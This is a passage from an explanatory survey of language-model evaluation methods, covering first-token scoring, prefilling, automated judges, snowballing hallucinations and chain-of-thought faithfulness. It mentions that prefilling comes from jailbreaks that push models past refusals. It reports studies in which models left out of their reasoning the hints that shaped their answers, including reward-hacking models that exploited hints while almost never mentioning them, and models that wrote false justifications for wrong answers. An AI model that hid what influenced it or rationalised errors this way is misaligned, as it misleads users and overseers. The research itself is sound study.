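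Another fault is that models favour certain positions in a list. Pasa and colleagues show the three statements in three rotated orders, so that each appears once in every position, and average the scores. Suppose that a statement's score is the sum of cᵢ, which depends on its content, and bⱼ, which depends on its position. Its average is then:

cᵢ + (b₁ + b₂ + b₃) / 3

The second term is the same for every statement, so it cannot affect which one the system chooses. This works only if the position effect does not depend on the statement's content. The system labelled all three statements correctly for 949 of 1,000 English test items, but the researchers did not test it without rotation, so we don't know how much rotation contributed.

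An average can also hide how unstable a model is. If each pair of sentences appears in both orders, a model that always chooses the first sentence will get 50% right, which looks like guessing. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) therefore reports both accuracy and how often the model chooses the same sentence when the order changes.

### Prefilling the response

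Neither pooling nor rotation helps if the model is about to write a preamble. Cappelletti and colleagues distinguish two ways the first token can mislead. In what they call misalignment, the most probable token is not an option letter, such as "I" in "I believe the answer is A". In misinterpretation, it is an option letter used as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C". Checking that the first token is a valid letter catches misalignment but not misinterpretation.

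Their remedy is prefilling. The evaluator inserts a phrase directly after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model treats the phrase as text it has already written. The default phrase was "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The evaluator then reads the letter probabilities after the colon, as in usual first-token scoring. The technique came from attacks on safety training, in which an opening such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" leads a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

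Cappelletti and colleagues tested eight chat models on 14 benchmarks. They compared plain first-token scoring with prefilling and with an instruction in the prompt to answer only with one of the options. All three methods chose the most probable option letter. Accuracy on MMLU, in per cent, was:

| Model | Plain first token | With instruction | With prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.9 | 70.2 | 72.1 |
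| Gemma 7B | 45.9 | 48.1 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1 | 63.7 | 68.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 76.4 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 65.1 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 68.9 | 68.3 | 69.1 |

Gemma 2 9B gained 38 points from prefilling, but the instruction alone gave it 36. Qwen 2 7B barely changed because it usually began its answers with a letter anyway. Prefilling was better than the instruction mainly because it was more dependable. It did not lower MMLU accuracy for any of the eight models, while the instruction lowered it for four.

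The plain scores also show that letter probabilities can be informative even when the model would not begin its answer with a letter. Llama 3.1 8B would have begun with a letter on fewer than a tenth of MMLU questions, yet ranking the letters gave the right answer 63.1% of the time. Both Gemma models always began with "The", and their rankings were much less informative. A low share of valid first tokens is therefore a warning sign, but it does not show how informative the letter probabilities are.

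Prefilling raised that share to over 99% for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but only to 41.2% for Phi-4. On SIQA, a test of social reasoning, it lowered Ministral 8B's share from 94.3% to 71.5%. An evaluator still has to check what the model would write after the inserted phrase.

To look for misinterpretation, the researchers counted how many different tokens followed a valid letter and divided this by the share of valid letters. A model that always writes "A." has a low ratio, while one that continues with many different words may be using "A" as an article. For Llama on MMLU, prefilling cut the ratio nearly ninetyfold, from 4.38 to 0.05. The larger share of valid letters explains about a tenfold fall, and the rest came from far fewer different tokens following the letters. This evidence is indirect because the measure does not check what any letter meant in its sentence.

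Prefilling also brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy. For Llama on MMLU, the average gap between the two fell from 0.206 to 0.129 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Whether prefilling reveals the model's answer

Plain first-token scoring measures P(o | x), while prefilling measures P(o | x, f), where f is the inserted phrase. The prefilled probability is one term in the earlier sum over beginnings, without the factor P(f | x) for how likely the model was to begin that way. If the model would almost always have written something equivalent to f, this probability is close to the full sum. That is plausible for Gemma 2, which tends to open with "The correct answer is", so prefilling would only skip a preamble.

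The interpretation is less convincing if the model would otherwise have reasoned first, refused, or rejected every option. Prefilling then measures the answer the model would give if it had already committed to answering. That can be useful to know, but it doesn't show what the model would do with the original prompt. Tests of values that force a model to choose one letter have the same problem.

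A drop in accuracy is also hard to explain if prefilling only reveals an existing answer. On Moral Stories, a benchmark of everyday moral decisions, Gemma 7B fell from 77.5% to 64.3% when prefilled with the default phrase. Its score varied widely with the phrase, averaging 70.4% across ten phrasings with a standard deviation of about seven points, compared with only 0.4 points on MMLU. Instructing the model to answer only with an option also lowered its Moral Stories score, to 65.7%, which suggests that demanding an immediate letter was part of the cause.

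Cappelletti and colleagues found that most other results changed little across phrasings, but some of their figures for Phi-4 and Zephyr 7B cannot be right. On RACE, a reading test, Phi-4 scored 73.4% with the default phrase but averaged 87.2% over ten phrases that included it, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Zephyr's scores are almost exactly the reverse, at 87.3% and 73.4%, so one table probably has the two models' scores swapped. The same pattern appears on LogiQA, a logic test, which casts doubt on the 5.8-point gain that the paper reports there for Phi-4 from other phrasings.

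The most direct check is to compare the prefilled answer to each question with the finished answer the model gives when it writes freely. Cappelletti and colleagues collected free responses but compared only overall accuracy. Prefilling was usually at least as accurate as the free responses, except on some tests that need more reasoning. But two methods can be equally accurate and still give different answers to many questions, so prefilling may measure knowledge well but fail to predict what a user would read.

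### Scores from automated judges

Many evaluations use one model to grade another's responses. If the judge writes "4" on a scale from 1 to 5, the probabilities of the five rating tokens show whether it nearly wrote "3", which the rating alone does not. In an invented example, one judge gives 4 a probability of 90% and splits the rest equally between 3 and 5. Another gives 2, 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 25%, 30%, 40% and 5%. Both would write "4" under greedy decoding, but their probability-weighted average scores are 4.0 and 3.25.

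*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) tested how informative these probabilities are by comparing human grades with those of three models on 5,717 answers to questions about images. The most confident model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, put more than 99% of the probability on one score in 83% of cases, but its most probable score matched the human score only 32.1% of the time. Its probabilities were therefore a poor guide to whether a score was right.

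The small probabilities were still useful. Kumar and colleagues used about half of the graded answers to learn how the five log-probabilities related to human scores. For each remaining answer, they then predicted a range that should contain the human score 90% of the time. Gemini's ranges were the narrowest of the three, apparently because even its very small probabilities helped show which other scores were plausible. Its ranges still averaged 2.85 points on a scale that spans four. The judges were better at ranking responses than at giving them reliable scores. Each human score came from one person, which added noise.

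A judge can also explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. Reading the verdict at the first token makes this impossible, so it matters how much the explanation helps. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with SAGE, a set of 650 questions with six candidate answers each. Thirteen judges compared every pair of answers in both orders. In the easy version the answers came from six models of different ability, and in the hard version all six came from the same model. Judges either explained and then gave a verdict, or gave only a verdict. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which a judge's two verdicts were inconsistent:

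| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explained | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |

Without the explanation, ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent on the easy pairs. On the hard pairs, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. Feng and colleagues suggest that weaker models need the explanation more than strong ones, but without it GPT-4o mini became more consistent and GPT-5 Chat became slightly less consistent. Also, a reasoning model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro may still think before it answers, even when told to give only a verdict.

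These results concern written verdicts, so they do not directly show how well token probabilities would do. They do show that answering immediately makes some judges less consistent but not others. Because they measure consistency rather than correctness, a judge that called every pair a tie would score perfectly.

Reading the probabilities could make some inconsistencies less serious. Suppose a judge gives whichever answer comes first a 55% chance of being better. Under greedy decoding, it picks the first answer in both orders, so its two written verdicts contradict each other. Averaging the probabilities over both orders gives each answer 50%, which correctly reflects that the judge has no preference. An evaluator can also combine the methods by letting the judge explain and then reading the probabilities where it states its score. This takes as much computation as a written verdict but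 also shows how close the decision was.

### Missing access and missing reasoning

Many of these methods are unavailable for leading commercial models. Hu and Levy note that OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary token log-probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted their paper. Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025) reports that most models in OpenAI's GPT-5 and o-series provide no log-probabilities, partly because their reasoning is hidden. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 provide them only with reasoning effort set to "none", so evaluators who need them must test these models in a mode that many users don't choose for difficult questions.

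Even when the probabilities are available, a forced first token measures only what the model can answer without reasoning. In Cappelletti and colleagues' tests, prefilling did noticeably worse than free responses on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, and on the science questions of ARC-Challenge when Llama 3.1 70B extracted the free answers.

Reading the probabilities after a chain of thought avoids this, but loses much of the advantage over sampling. The model has to generate the reasoning first, so the method no longer takes little compute. It also gives only P(a | x, r), the probability of the answer after one particular chain r. If one chain in a hundred leads to a harmful answer, the probabilities after the other 99 may not reveal it. The evaluator therefore has to sample many chains, and the calculation about rare answers applies again.

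### When the probabilities are wrong

Zenn and Geiping, in *When are likely answers right?*, compared the probability of responses with their correctness across models, tasks and methods of generating text. More probable responses were often more correct, but not always. Methods that search for the most probable response often found ones that were more probable but less correct.

Token probabilities also don't reliably reflect the chances described in a prompt. When Kensho described a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, GPT-4o put 99.7% on "red" as the colour someone drew, although the chance of red was about 50%. The 99.7% would be reasonable if the question were which colour is more likely.

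*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) studies this gap in about 1,300 scenarios. A revised version tests ten open models available in late 2025. When the prompt described several options as equally likely, the models usually favoured the one labelled "A". Gemma 3 27B gave it 99% with two options and 91% with four. Llama 3.3 70B gave it 72% and 36%.

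Their most striking case concerns Sam, a hospital worker. The prompt gives rates of illness for staff in surgical wards, who make up 18% of the total, and for everyone else. Burnout affects 8% of the surgical staff and 16% of the others, while anxiety affects 13% and 10%. Sam's ward is unknown, so the overall rates are:

- **Burnout:** 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16% = 14.6%
- **Anxiety:** 0.18 × 13% + 0.82 × 10% = 10.5%

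Llama 3.3 70B was given a multiple-choice question about how likely Sam was to have anxiety. It assigned a probability of 99.96% to the correct option, which was "11%". The researchers then prefilled a response that stopped just before naming Sam's most likely condition. The model assigned a probability of 99.08% to "anxiety", although burnout was more likely.

One prompt requires a single rate, and the other requires a comparison of several rates. Mondal and colleagues also used token probabilities to score the multiple-choice answers, so the case does not compare a first-token answer with a finished answer to the same question. It does show that a model can assign nearly all the probability to a wrong answer when prefilling makes it answer before doing the arithmetic. When the researchers let the response continue, the model calculated 14.56% for burnout and 10.54% for anxiety, but still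 concluded that Sam was most likely to have anxiety.

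## The case that the explanation only defends an answer already chosen

In the example of Sam, the hospital worker, Llama 3.3 70B's first-token answer and its finished answer agreed, and both were wrong. Some researchers expect this kind of agreement because they think that once a response opens with a verdict, the model writes the rest to fit it. If they are right, a matching ending shows only that the response is consistent, not that the model judged the question well.

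The mechanism follows from the order in which a model writes. If a response consists of a verdict v followed by an explanation e, its probability is:

P(v, e | x) = P(v | x) × P(e | x, v)

The model picks the verdict before it writes any of the explanation. The verdict then stays in the context, so the model is more likely to write text that would normally follow it. People who write "No" usually go on to give reasons for "no", and models learn from what people write. A wrong verdict therefore makes false supporting claims more probable.

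### Consistency and faithfulness

An explanation is consistent if it supports the answer it comes with, and faithful if it reflects what determined that answer. A reader can check consistency from the text alone, but not faithfulness. Suppose a model chooses B because the prompt mentions that a professor favours it. If the model then gives a sound biological argument for B and leaves out the professor, its explanation is consistent but not faithful.

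Whether an explanation comes before or after the answer does not determine whether it is faithful. A model might answer that 51 is not prime because its internal computation found the factors 3 and 17, and then write "No, 51 is 3 × 17". The explanation comes second but reports the real reason. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) also notes that reasoning can be faithful even when it is written after the conclusion is fixed, and unfaithful even when it helps to produce the conclusion.

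### Snowballing errors in 2023

The best-known evidence for the mechanism comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- Is a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? The right answer is always yes.
- Did any US senator represent a given state and attend a given college? The right answer is always no.
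- Does a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities contain a route from one city to another? The right answer is always no.

Zhang and colleagues chose questions they thought a model could not reliably answer in one step. A model does a limited amount of computation before each token, and theoretical results suggest that this is too little for large problems of the first and third kinds. Writing out intermediate steps gives the model more computation, but a model that starts with "Yes" or "No" answers before it has written any.

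GPT-4 began its answer with "yes" or "no" on 95.67% of the questions, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) did so on 98.40%. Whenever either model answered wrongly, it went on to justify the answer. For example, when asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said no and gave the factors 13 and 745, whose product is 9,685.

The researchers then took the false claim out of each wrong answer and asked the same model about it in a new conversation. GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677. Zhang and colleagues call a false claim "snowballed" if the model rejects it when asked separately. They also repeated the original questions with "Let's think step by step" added at the end. The results, in per cent, were:

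| Questions | Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with a snowballed claim | Wrong answers with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | ChatGPT | 82.0 | 96.6 | 27.8 |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 88.4 | 94.3 | 4.2 |
| Primes | ChatGPT | 67.8 | 36.9 | 0.4 |
| Primes | GPT-4 | 74.8 | 92.5 | 7.4 |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 30.6 | 68.6 | 0.0 |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 74.3 | 0.0 |

On average, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. (The paper's counts for ChatGPT on senators, 98 out of 153, give 64.1% rather than 68.6%.)

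The prime numbers are the weakest part of this evidence. A model that answered "No" to everything would get every prime wrong and then correctly deny every factor, without any snowballing. A bias toward "No" can't explain the other two sets, where the models first wrongly answered "Yes" and later answered "No".

Reasoning before answering removed most of the errors, so the models had been capable of much better answers than their opening verdicts. Errors could still snowball, because a false step in the reasoning had the same effect as a wrong verdict at the start. GPT-4 still got 58 questions wrong, and 55 of those responses contained a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. In one response, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, and then made up a third.

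These results show that a model can have a low mismatch rate and still be wrong most of the time. Nearly every response opened with its verdict, and Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 correct itself in only a few cases, so first-token scoring and full-text scoring would have agreed on almost every question. GPT-4 was wrong on 83% of the questions.

### Snowballing in newer models

Both models are long out of date, and nobody seems to have published results for the leading models of 2026 on the three question sets. Reasoning models now work through such questions before answering, which should prevent most of these errors.

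*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested newer open models on long factual answers instead of yes/no questions, to see whether one unsupported claim makes the next more likely. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8B model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The smaller model was still much less reliable. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported 74% of the time, compared with 29% for the 8B model. The ratios imply rates of about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim.

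Difficult topics could produce runs of false claims even if no claim influenced the next. Chakrabarti therefore looked only at responses that mixed supported and unsupported claims, and still found the effect. In another experiment, a stronger model adjusted the token probabilities at risky points after a first false claim. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74%. The result suggests that early mistakes contribute to later ones, although the adjustment may also have added some of the stronger model's knowledge.

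In a small test reported in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its thinking mode off, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model answered correctly in all 100 runs when a ten-line prompt told it to describe the situation and the task before recommending anything. Jo then put the same instructions inside a 60-line prompt from an interview-coaching product, which also told the model to lead with specifics. With the longer prompt, the model answered correctly in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

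Jo blames the instruction to put the conclusion first. But the long prompt differed in many other ways, and Jo did not test the order by itself. The explanations also did not always defend the verdict. One response began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained that the car must be at the car wash. With the second profile, Jo's text search found this point in seven responses, only two of which recommended driving.

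Answering first is not always worse. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system that picks the one true statement about a picture. Making a 7B model write its answer before its reasons changed 39 of 500 predictions, correcting 29 errors and introducing eight. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) gives examples of how reasoning can do harm in such tasks. One model accepted a correct statement about an orange object when it answered first. When it reasoned first, it rejected the statement, concluding that the object was not separate because it was attached to a pitcher. These results fit the account by Zhang and colleagues, who expected answering first to cause trouble only on questions that take several steps.

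### When the reasoning comes first but leaves out the cause

Something in the prompt may push a model towards an answer. The model may then argue for that answer in its chain of thought without mentioning the push, even though it has not yet stated an answer to defend.

Researchers test this with hints. They ask a question once as it stands and once with a hint that points to a different option. If the answer switches to the hinted option, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint:

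mention rate = (switches where the reasoning mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested models with biased prompts in a 2023 paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Some prompts, for instance, included solved examples whose answers followed a pattern in their position, while others attributed an answer to an authority. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that these features changed the models' answers to tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, but did not appear in the reasoning. Jo reports that accuracy fell by up to 36%.

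In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. By Young's account, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Models trained with rewards for exploiting hints used them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

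Young repeated the experiment with 12 open reasoning models, 498 questions and similar hints, all of which pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. They mentioned the hint in 69.7% of these, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered more:

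| What the hint claimed | Hint mentioned after a switch |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this letter | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 74.8% of the time in this experiment, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, the criteria for a mention were broader, and the model may have been updated since. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Some answers may also have changed for reasons other than the hint, since Young ran each version of a question only once.

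The result also depends on whether the thinking block or the visible reply counts as the explanation. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of thinking blocks but only 28.6% of visible replies. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A user who reads only the reply may get an argument that omits the hint, even though the thinking block mentioned it.

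In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models in December 2025 and found a much lower figure. The models mentioned hints in 20.7% of trials, ranging from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3 235B. But Mehta counted every trial, including those where the hint had no effect. A model that ignores a misleading hint and answers correctly has no influence from the hint to report, so this figure doesn't measure faithfulness.

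When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the question was leading, and the models could still find the hint in the conversation. In another condition, where the prompt told models to look for hints before answering, they reported a hint in 68.2% of questions that contained none.

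### Arguments that change with the question

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for similar behaviour with ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of comparison questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". The right answer is yes to one question and no to the other, so a model that gives the same answer to both must get one wrong.

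One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. By the same reasoning, the answer to the reversed question is yes, but the model reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents and answered no again. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and to the reversed one in 126 of 200.

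Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question from 15 models. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Its answers to that group of questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
3. The question it got wrong more often was one where the right answer went against that leaning.

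The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a small thinking budget, had two unfaithful pairs, or 0.04%. The behaviour was rare in the best reasoning models of early 2025, at least on short factual questions. These rates cover only inconsistencies that the paired questions can reveal, so they would miss a model that used the same bad argument for both questions.

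The researchers think that a model often leans towards yes or no before it produces an argument. They found signs of this leaning in the models' internal activations before the reasoning began, but they acknowledge that they have not established the cause. Reversing a question may simply lead a model to recall different facts, such as a different release date for the same film. In the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved changed facts without a change of argument, which fits this explanation. In 18%, the argument changed while the facts stayed the same, which differences in recall can't explain.

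The same paper reports a related problem in proofs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, was asked for which exponents n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has positive whole-number solutions. It tried one example for n = 2, then wrote that it had ruled out every n from 2 upwards after "careful examination". Its final answer, that only n = 1 works, was correct, but its written argument did not prove this. Full-text scoring would give credit for the answer without detecting the gap in the proof.

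A model can also argue for a false claim when the user's question assumes it is true. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested how models respond to such questions. Even with reasoning, the models failed to challenge 37% to 70% of the claims when the question presupposed them most strongly. The researchers read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen3 32B had supported a false claim. In 82% of them, the model made small errors while gathering evidence for the claim, and later steps built on those errors. Reasoning still raised average accuracy by 2% to 11%.

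### What an unmentioned hint leaves open

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a model can rely on its written reasoning even when that reasoning leaves out the hint. The hint may change the reasoning, which may then lead to the hinted answer. The explanation is then incomplete, but the hint experiments don't show that it had no effect on the answer.

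They first reproduced the usual result with three small models. At least 80% of the switches to a hinted answer came with no mention of the hint. They then replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots and asked for the answer again. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. The reasoning therefore mattered in a substantial share of cases, though in most settings the majority of answers stayed the same without it.

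Next, they separated the two routes by which a hint can act. Let x be the original question and c the reasoning it produces, and let x_h and c_h be the question and reasoning with the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is how much the probability of the hinted answer changes when we add the hint but keep the old reasoning. The indirect effect is how much it changes when we use the new reasoning without the hint. In an invented example, the probability is 5% with the old reasoning and no hint, 35% with the old reasoning and the hint, and 45% with the new reasoning and no hint. The direct effect is then 30 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40, so the new reasoning makes the hinted answer more likely even without the hint.

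When the hint was a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found that it had an indirect effect on the answer, through the reasoning, in all three models on every task, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. When the prompt gave the answer in metadata tags, the direct effect, which bypasses the reasoning, was generally larger, a pattern closer to post-hoc rationalisation. Subtle marks beside the suggested answer worked mainly through the reasoning. In a larger reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, the reasoning produced with the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

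The model the researchers used to detect mentions of the hint performed poorly. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated the three-dots test on responses that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusion held.

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) also found signs that cues a model doesn't mention influence its answer through its reasoning. It tracked the probability of a planted wrong answer as a 14B reasoning model worked through medical questions. This probability typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the reasoning when the prompt contained misleading evidence, and about 70% of the way through when the prompt only suggested an answer. The researchers did not compare this with unmanipulated reasoning, so the later rise may partly reflect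 when the model normally settles on an answer.

A common test for post-hoc reasoning is whether the model gives the same answer without the reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that this test does not identify the same cases as tests of faithfulness. Answers mostly stayed the same when the model began with a strong belief, but its reasoning was more often unfaithful when its belief was weak.

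Explanations can be informative even when the model writes them after its answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, inserted random words into questions and recorded whether each word changed the answer (I = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and whether the explanation mentioned it (M). Their score is the correlation between the two:

φ = corr(M, I)

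A positive score means that explanations mention the inserted words that changed the answer more often than those that did not. A model could not raise its score by repeating the whole question, because it would then mention every inserted word, whether or not that word changed the answer. The researchers tested 62 models with the explanation either before or after the answer, and larger models generally scored higher. The test covers only single inserted words, but it provides evidence against the claim that explanations *only* defend an answer.

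Still, knowing that reasoning influenced an answer gives the reader only limited reassurance. If a professor's opinion led the model to collect arguments for B, those arguments may have produced the answer, but the reader would not know that the model would have argued for another option if the professor had preferred it.

### Asking for a justification can improve the first answer

If a model writes its answer first, the justification cannot have helped to produce it. But the *request* for a justification is already in the prompt and can affect the answer. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, tested this by instructing models to state the final answer immediately and then justify it. With this added instruction, δ, the model draws its answer from P(v | x, δ) instead of P(v | x).

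They compared this with asking for the answer directly, using 13 models on nine benchmarks with reasoning modes off. The first answers were more accurate in 99 of the 117 combinations. The gains varied widely:

| Model and test | Direct answer | Answer, then justification |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, AMC 8 (school mathematics contest) | 19.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, GPQA (graduate science) | 43.6% | 58.7% |
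| Claude Haiku 4.5, BIG-Bench Hard | 60.9% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 54.5% | 53.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM8K (school word problems) | 22.7% | 21.2% |

The average relative gain of 15.6% makes the effect sound larger than it usually was. On one difficult contest, Llama 3.1 8B went from 1.44% to 2.88%, a relative gain of 100%.

Sin and colleagues suggest that a model, while producing one token, also computes some of what it will need for later ones. If so, having to justify an answer would affect how the model arrives at it. To check this, they replaced the justification with a summary or a confidence rating. On GPQA, average accuracy was 32.6% with a summary, 34.5% with a confidence rating and 35.9% with a justification. The order was the same on the two other tests, but the differences were small. The wording of the request matters, but the experiment does not directly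 show what happens inside the model.

They also trained ten models on justifications alone, without rewarding them for producing the right answer. In 66 of 90 combinations, the trained models' first answers were more accurate than those given with the instruction. Learning to write justifications can therefore change which answer a model gives, even though the answer comes first.

This result complicates the third view but does not refute it. A better first answer does not make the justification faithful, and the model still writes it with that answer in its context. The result also does not show that answering first works as well as reasoning first, because the main comparison was with direct answers. On the hardest contest problems, every model's accuracy remained below 17%.

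### Plausible explanations and automated judges

An explanation that defends a wrong answer can also mislead whoever grades the answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured this with 14 models that can read images. Each model saw a picture, a question and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers kept the 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones fixed and changed only the explanations.

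| Explanation shown to the judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Justification written after the answer | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought that led to the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary justification did as much harm as an argument designed to persuade. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect" after seeing it without an explanation, adding a plausible explanation led the judge to accept the same answer 36% to 39% of the time. With generic text that didn't support the answer, the judge accepted it 10% of the time.

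The judges also accepted more right answers, so the explanations mainly made them more lenient. Cai and colleagues separate leniency from the ability to tell right from wrong with two quantities from signal detection theory. Let R_w and R_r be the shares of wrong and right answers that a judge rejects, and let z convert a share into a position on the normal curve:

discrimination d′ = z(R_w) − z(R_r)

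strictness c = ½ [z(R_w) + z(R_r)]

Calculated from the averages in the table, strictness falls from −0.46 to −0.84 when a justification is added, while discrimination rises slightly, from 0.54 to 0.61. When the researchers calculated both measures for each judge separately, average strictness clearly fell, but discrimination did not clearly change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, which hides a much larger drop in the share of wrong answers the judges detected.

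Explanations did not make every judge more lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 67.7% when they came with a justification, and GPT-5.6 Luna also became better at rejecting them. But on a second set of pictures, explanations made Luna more lenient too. Even on easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time themselves, persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

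In full-text scoring, a persuasive argument can affect the score when a judge must decide whether a response is right without a reference answer. This is less likely if the judge only identifies the chosen option and software compares it with an answer key. Cai and colleagues found a larger effect when they merged the answer and explanation into a single response, which is how chat models normally write. Telling judges to be conservative, or to solve the question first, raised the average rejection rate for wrong answers, but the benefit varied by judge. The conservative instruction raised the rate by 22.7 points for Gemma 3 12B and lowered it by one point for InternVL3.5 8B.

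## How much of the disagreement is formatting and how much is a changed answer

A mismatch rate counts two kinds of disagreement the same way. In one, the first-token answer and the written answer differ only because the response began with "Sure", and a better prompt removes the conflict. In the other, the model finished with a different answer from the one its first token favoured, and the evaluator has to choose which answer to record.

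A conflict can arise in four ways. The responses in this table are invented answers to the glucose question, where the right option is A:

| Kind of conflict | First-token answer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No answer at the first token | C | "Sure! The answer is A." |
| Refusal in the text | A | "I can't give medical advice." |
| Open correction | B | "B. Actually, exercise lets glucose in without insulin, so it's A." |
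| Unresolved contradiction | B | "B. Glucose enters through GLUT4, even without insulin." |

The response that begins with "Sure!" never states C, but this doesn't show that the conflict is only about formatting. A few polite words before the answer add no information, while three paragraphs of reasoning may lead the model to a different option. An evaluator can help separate these cases by prefilling the response with a neutral phrase such as "The answer is" and checking which letter is most probable next. If that letter matches the finished answer, the conflict came from formatting. If it still differs, the text leading up to the finished answer probably changed the model's choice.

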